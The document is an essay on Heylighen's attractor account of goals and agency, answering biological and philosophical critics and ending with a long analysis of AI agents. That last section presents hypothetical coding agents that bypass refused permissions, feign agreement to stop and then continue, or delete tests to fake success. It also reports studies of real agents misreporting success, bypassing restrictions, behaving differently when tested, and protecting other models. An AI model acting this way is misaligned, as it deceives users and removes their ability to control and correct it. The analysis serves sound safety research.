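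Heylighen could reply that the energy test doesn't apply to Lenia, where there is no energy to measure. The computer uses electricity, but it would apply the same rule to an empty grid, so the electricity doesn't sustain the pattern in particular. This reply raises a problem for reaction networks, which have a similar gap. Busseniers and colleagues say that their formalism still needs a measure of entropy, which they connect with being far from equilibrium. Without one, a modeller can't tell from a list of reactions whether the system meets Heylighen's condition and has to know it from elsewhere, as with the sunlight missing from the ecosystem model.

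One possible repair to the energy condition is to ask instead whether a state lasts only because production keeps pace with loss. A living cell passes this test, while a ball at rest fails it. Lenia's patterns plausibly pass, since the growth function lowers values as well as raising them. This test would preserve much of the reason for the energy condition without requiring thermodynamics, but it would replace the condition Heylighen states.

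The condition may also be too broad. Bedau describes the vortex that forms as a bath drains. It needs a continual flow of water, so it is far from equilibrium. But he denies that water is good for the vortex in the way it is for a plant, because the vortex has no interests of its own. Heylighen could exclude the vortex only by showing that it isn't resilient enough, as the Center Leo Apostel's researchers argue for convection cells.

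### Failure, error and the standard of success

Bedau thinks no condition on a system's dynamics will solve the problem. He proposes that equilibrium systems fail to be goal-directed when their behaviour is of no value to anything. To test this, he imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on an organ like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its return to the centre serves the creature's goal of staying upright. Since the dynamics are the same in both cases, Bedau concludes that the benefit to the creature makes the marble's behaviour goal-directed.

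An attractor theorist can answer that the relevant system has changed. The creature's muscles now respond to the marble, and marble, muscles and body together have an attractor that the bowl alone lacks. Bedau anticipates an appeal to the larger system and points out that a simple equilibrium system doesn't gain a goal by being part of a solar system, so size and complexity aren't enough. But Heylighen also requires self-maintenance, and a creature maintains itself in a way that a solar system doesn't. The example is therefore a weaker objection to his account than to the older accounts Bedau attacks.

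Malfunction is harder to handle. Bedau objects that if every equilibrium system is treated as goal-directed, a defective system would count as directed at the wrong goal. In mammals, for example, the kidneys and muscles together keep the blood at about 90% water. Suppose a disease changed them so that the blood settled at 85% and returned there after every drink. A doctor would say the system was failing, but on the attractor definition it would be achieving a new goal.

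The theory can support the doctor's verdict if staying alive is an attractor for the whole organism and blood at 85% makes the animal more likely to leave that attractor's basin. The energy condition rules out death as a competing goal, because a dead body drifts towards equilibrium. But some chronic illnesses are stable ways of staying alive, so they don't clearly count as failures relative to the whole organism's attractor.

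An animal can also make a mistake when nothing has broken down. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues approach goal-directedness through mistakes in *Mistakes in action*. A woodpecker that drills into a trunk with no grubs has made a mistake, although nothing pushed it off course. Heylighen and Beigi's basic model can hardly account for such mistakes. They treat each step towards the attractor as intentional and each disturbance as external, so an agent's own actions never count as errors. John's mistake about the bus, however, comes from his own false belief.

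Under Heylighen's standard for beliefs, if an action brings an agent closer to its desired situation, the beliefs behind the action are justified and we can assume they are true. But someone who boards the wrong bus, believing it goes to the stadium, can still get there because of a diversion. One success doesn't show that the belief was true, and an account of error needs to distinguish success from true belief.

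Some theorists look for the missing standard in self-maintenance. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, argue that norms emerge in systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium and that representation ultimately rests on them. The idea is appealing because a cell, unlike a stone, stops existing unless certain processes continue, so those processes can go well or badly for the cell.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, come closest to Heylighen. They describe goals as "transient attractors" in an organism's field of perception and movement. The word "transient" fits ordinary behaviour, since reaching for a cup is a goal for only a second or two. On their account, error is possible because each goal belongs to a network of means and ends that connects it to the organism's self-maintenance, so the attractor doesn't supply the norm by itself. They offer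 this as an alternative to the common view that biological norms come from natural selection, on which a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so.

Heylighen and his colleagues already provide most of what such an account needs. The Center Leo Apostel calls survival the "primary, universal goal", and Busseniers and colleagues treat seeking food or safety as subsidiary to it. On this view, the woodpecker errs because its drilling doesn't help to feed it. But Busseniers and colleagues also say that systems sometimes have goals that are independent of survival or go against it. A standard based on survival would count a hunger striker's refusal of a meal as a failure, even though the striker is doing what they set out to do.

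Heylighen might say that a descriptive theory doesn't have to supply standards. *The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024) accepts that values can't be derived from facts, and compares a description of the world to a map, which doesn't show anyone where they should go. It does, however, find an "implicit value" in its evolutionary worldview, the search for fitness and synergy. This reply wouldn't answer Bedau, because his claim that water is good for a plant isn't an ethical one, and biologists can investigate whether it's true. A theory of goals still has to explain success and failure in this modest sense.

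Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea locate the source of direction differently. According to a seminar notice from CLEA, the Center Leo Apostel, McShea's "field theory" holds that goal-directedness arises when a higher-level field directs a lower-level entity immersed in it. For example, a food gradient extends well beyond the bacterium swimming up it, so it can still guide the bacterium after a wrong turn. Heylighen would put the bacterium and the gradient into one state space and look for an attractor there. Both descriptions predict that the bacterium will get back on course, but field theory gives more weight to the structure around it.

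That makes deviation easy to understand, because the field stays in place while the entity strays. It doesn't obviously solve the problem of the ball, which is also immersed in a gravitational field. And it doesn't explain why following a field would be a success for the entity.

Babcock and McShea share Heylighen's view that purpose is compatible with ordinary physics. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), they argue that their account is consistent with physical determinism. They differ from him more on agency. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), they connect it with control inside a hierarchically organized system, whereas Heylighen thinks it arises from continuing interaction between systems.

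### Does agency add anything to biology?

DiFrisco and Gawne, writing in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argue that biologists should reject the recent "agency perspective" because its central claims are misguided and accepting them would set biology back. They object to its attempt to revive an Aristotelian view of purposes as real and rooted in individual organisms, rather than explained by natural selection acting on populations. They examine what this view says about goal-directedness, non-mechanistic explanation and self-determination, and think that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

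DiFrisco and Gawne cite Corning and colleagues' volume, which contains Heylighen's chapter, as an example of the trend. But much of their argument doesn't apply to him. He explains goal-directedness through ordinary causal processes, including feedback. Busseniers and colleagues say that natural selection eliminated systems that didn't effectively pursue survival and reproduction. Heylighen also denies that agency belongs to organisms in isolation.

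Some of his language invites the criticism. Heylighen and Beigi call the mechanistic description of the world "fundamentally incomplete", by which they mean that quantum events such as radioactive decay have no fully determining cause. That gives a biologist no reason to doubt that molecules and cells can explain how an organism keeps warm. Busseniers and colleagues write that a goal-directed system can "decide its own direction", but in their models this amounts to circular causality, with the products of some reactions feeding into others. If self-determination means no more than this, it is compatible with mechanism.

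A harder objection for Heylighen is that his concept of agency may not be useful. He defines an agent operationally, by how it responds to conditions, and not as an extra cause that biologists have overlooked. This protects the theory from the charge of mysticism, but it also means that calling something an agent doesn't further explain its behaviour. *Relational agency* claims that evolutionary theory needs a new ontology. To support that claim, he would need cases in which the ontology led biologists to a result they would otherwise have missed. The reaction models don't provide such a case, because their results follow from the reactions and their rates, whether or not anyone calls the components agents.

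The Lenia study gives some support to the other side. By asking what the patterns preserve and what they avoid, Cool and colleagues found that the disturbances that turn a pattern most are close to those that destroy it. They might not have looked for this without thinking of the patterns as possible agents. But the finding concerns a simulation, and they can state it entirely in terms of attractors and basins. So those concepts could be useful to biologists even if DiFrisco and Gawne are right that agency is not.

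## What the account implies about goals in AI systems

Heylighen writes about artificial intelligence mostly in terms of networks of people and machines, and says little about the goals of any single program. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he criticized the idea that an isolated machine could become superhumanly intelligent by repeatedly improving itself. He argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, so superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies. Today's AI agents browse the web and run code, so they aren't isolated in the way he had in mind.

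Heylighen calls this network the Global Brain and compares it to a nervous system for society. In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) predicted that within a few decades the network could supply any product or service at negligible cost. He named four main dangers during the transition: failures that cascade through a highly connected system, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a conservative backlash against rapid change. He did not include machines pursuing goals against their users' wishes.

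The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the same picture but worries more about control. In lectures at the University of Lisbon, Schneider (2024) described how AI services from separate companies might organize themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual techniques for keeping AI in line with human intentions.

Heylighen does not appear to have published anything on the goals of language models. The implications below are therefore inferred from his theory, and he might reject some of them.

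### A coding agent meets three obstacles

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. Suppose a user asks one to make a project's tests pass. These tests are small programs that check whether the software works, and three of the forty are failing because of a bug. While working, the agent finds that a package the project relies on is missing. Then the computer blocks it from changing a protected file. Finally, the user orders it to stop.

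Four agents could receive the same instruction and respond differently:

| Agent | Missing package | Refused permission | Order to stop | What the agent brings about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Installs it | Asks the user and waits | Stops | Passing tests, within the user's limits |
| B | Installs it | Changes the file by another route | Stops | Passing tests, until the user calls it off |
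| C | Installs it | Changes the file by another route | Agrees, then carries on | Passing tests, whatever the user says |
| D | Deletes the tests that need it | Deletes the tests that need the file | Stops | A clean test report |

If nothing goes wrong, all four agents fix the bug and finish with forty passing tests, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching an undisturbed run. Busseniers and colleagues adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. On this principle, an observer infers an agent's goal from the disturbances it compensates for, and the instruction is only one cause of its behaviour. Changing the instruction moves the attractor, as turning a thermostat's dial does, but here the same instruction produced four different attractors.

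Agent D has real counterparts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent that was supposed to update a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. This is a single path through the state space, so it doesn't establish that a clean report was the agent's goal. To find that out, someone would have to put the test back several times and see whether the agent kept removing it.

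Agent C resembles the AI agent in a simulation that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, played an office assistant named Atlas and found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. It raised them with a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, who decided to proceed. Atlas replied that it respected his decision, but continued working behind the scenes. Anyone who inferred its goal from that reply would have been wrong. Atlas's instructions had also told it to do the right thing "even when it's hard", so they arguably conflicted.

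The order to stop differs from the other two obstacles because users generally don't want an agent to overcome it. More resilience is usually better for a living cell, but a safe coding agent needs a basin of attraction that is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that it works around a missing package but stops when the user tells it to.

### Where the system ends

The table treats the model and its tools as one system. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, "passing tests" can't be an attractor, because it is a condition of files on a computer and the model only takes in and produces text. A missing package reaches it as an error message. But the model fits Heylighen's definition of an agent unusually well, because its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, typically stay unchanged while it works. In his notation, the process is model + failing tests → model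 + passing tests.

Once the system includes the tools and files, it has a feedback loop. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and gets the results back as input, much as a thermostat gets a reading from its sensor.

The result changes again if we include the user in the system. If the user notices that agent D has deleted some tests, restores them and asks again, the combined system may return to working software, even though the agent alone would have stopped at a clean report. The order to stop then becomes a correction that one part of the system applies to another, rather than an outside disturbance. With agent C, the user and the agent push the combined system towards different states, and we can't tell from the rules for each which will prevail.

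The definition of an attractor doesn't settle which of these boundaries is correct, so the choice depends on what someone wants to predict. A company deciding whether to release a model will care most about what stays the same from one user to the next, so a narrow boundary makes sense. Schneider's megasystems are a reason to consider wider boundaries too, since testing each service separately could miss an attractor that exists only when the services interact.

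### What tests of language models measure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes disturbances that nobody planned as a test of goals. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round a limit in one of its tools. According to Junghwan Park's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that the model could not finish a task as given and got round a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is also one of Heylighen's five marks of a goal. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports a case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have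 stopped just before submitting them.

These cases show that the models sometimes behave like agent B, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not report how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs. The company was also searching its records for unintended actions, so it would not have found cases where a model met a restriction and stopped. Estimating the size of a basin requires counting both the runs where a model took unintended actions and the runs where it stopped.

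Controlled experiments can do this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score the model's abilities allow − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after taking imprecise measurements of their heights. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill, tested separately, would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures less accurately would still score 1 if its towers were as tall on average as its skill allowed.

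The attractor definition has no counterpart to the second term in that fraction. A weak agent that tries everything and a strong agent that gives up early may return to the goal after exactly the same disturbances, and so have the same basin, but Everitt and colleagues would give them very different scores. Their measure also provides a standard by which a system can fall short of its goal even when nothing has pushed it off course, which critics found missing in Heylighen's theory.

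Some experiments included disturbances. In one task, the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of its updates. In another, a tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. These models date from spring 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same method can be used to test those. Everitt and colleagues tested only for pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt, not for goals that training may have given the models.

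In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of an unstated goal. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to walk through mazes to a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the maze, or swapped the start and the goal, which is good evidence of equifinality. They then put a key in some mazes that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model collected it in about two-thirds of runs.

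Nobody had asked the model to collect keys. In attractor terms, a key bends the model's path through the basin of the goal square and sometimes keeps it from arriving in time. The model usually moves on, so the key isn't a second attractor. An observer who checked only whether the model reaches its goal would miss this pull.

Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and these recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. They conclude that behavioural tests need to be combined with examining a model's internals, partly because a model with a bad goal could behave well when that served its purposes. Heylighen's definition doesn't require a goal to have an internal representation, but he could still treat such a representation as evidence of a goal. It might also help predict how a system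 will respond to untested disturbances.

Staged disturbances can mislead researchers about a system's goals. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model's understanding of a test's purpose is therefore part of its state, and the basin of attraction that researchers map in the laboratory may not be the one that matters in use.

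### Attractors that hardly look like goals

Language models also settle into states that few people would call goals. Anthropic (2025) reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, that conversations between two copies of the model tended to end with the copies exchanging gratitude and spiritual reflections. Many different openings led to this ending, as the attractor definition requires. The process also needs a continuing supply of electricity. Yet neither copy had instructions to reach this ending, and it doesn't obviously benefit either of them.

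If we apply Beer's principle strictly, spiritual conversation is a goal of the pair. It needn't be a goal of either copy, since each might behave differently with a human. A plausible explanation is positive feedback, in which each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more of its own until the conversation can't go any further in that direction. The models don't have to overcome any obstacle to converge in this way. A better test would add a third participant who keeps changing the subject. If the copies found new ways back to spiritual topics each time, the case for calling this a goal would be much stronger.

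The same point applies to more mundane examples. Arghal and colleagues cut off each maze run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route to filter out runs in which the model was stuck moving back and forth. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck taking the same measurement repeatedly, and they note that counting measurements can't separate habit from deliberate effort. A loop that a system never leaves is an attractor by definition. Engineers treat these loops as faults, but Heylighen would have to accept them as goals unless he could show that small disturbances end them.

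### Goals without survival

Busseniers and colleagues associate agency with intrinsic goals rather than goals that a designer imposes. Some biologists use a similar distinction to separate organisms from AI. Johannes Jaeger, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), argues that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm gets its target from outside. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein likewise contrast organisms with machines.

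Heylighen's criterion of self-maintenance allows for a more exact comparison. A commercial language model belongs to a network something like this:

- model + servers + electricity + tasks → model + servers + finished work
- finished work + customers → customers + money + tasks
- money + company → company + servers + electricity
- servers → scrap

If each reaction happens once, the network replaces everything it uses up and leaves a surplus of scrap. It is closed and self-maintaining, so it is an organization. The list omits the power stations and chip makers, as the ecosystem model omitted the sun. The model and its servers are not an organization by themselves, because nothing in them replaces the electricity they use or the machines that wear out. Any survival goal here belongs to the whole network, as Heylighen's idea of a Global Brain would suggest.

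To have such a goal of its own, a model would have to take over the company's role. It might earn money, rent servers and restore copies of itself after a failure. It would still depend on suppliers, but animals depend on plants for oxygen, so outside dependence can't disqualify it. The reaction notation doesn't specify how many of its own parts a system must replace to count as self-maintaining, so whoever draws up the list of reactions has to decide.

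Heylighen's energy condition requires the goal itself to be a far-from-equilibrium state, so a program doesn't meet it just by using electricity. Once the tests pass, the repaired files will stay as they are on a disk with the power off, which makes the finished task more like a ball at the bottom of a bowl than a heated room. An agent whose job is to keep a website running fits the condition better, because websites break down unless someone keeps fixing them.

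It would be odd if the second agent had a goal and the first did not. People also have goals whose results last without further effort, such as finishing a crossword. Heylighen can explain the crossword as a small part of the life of an organism that is far from equilibrium. He can't say the same of a coding agent, unless he counts the company and its customers as part of the system.

Under the broader definition in Busseniers and colleagues, a system that pursues a task has a goal, even if the goal was imposed on it or doesn't serve its survival. A coding agent that reliably gets around obstacles therefore has a goal, though not the kind of autonomy they attribute to organisms.

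The useless key fits neither category well, because no designer or user set it as a target and it does not help keep the model going. Park's summary offers a likely explanation for the workarounds in Anthropic's report. If training happens to reward a model for exploiting a loophole or bypassing a restriction, the model can learn that this works and do it elsewhere. Such tendencies come from the model's own organization in that they are in its weights, but the model did not produce those weights by maintaining itself. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models acting on motivations of their own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model. An AI system without a survival goal may therefore still pursue goals that people did not give it.

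It also doesn't guarantee that the system will allow people to switch it off. Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI must be excessively goal-directed to use unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. An organism finds food in order to stay alive, whereas agent C has to keep running because the tests are still failing. Once they pass, it has no further reason to resist being switched off.
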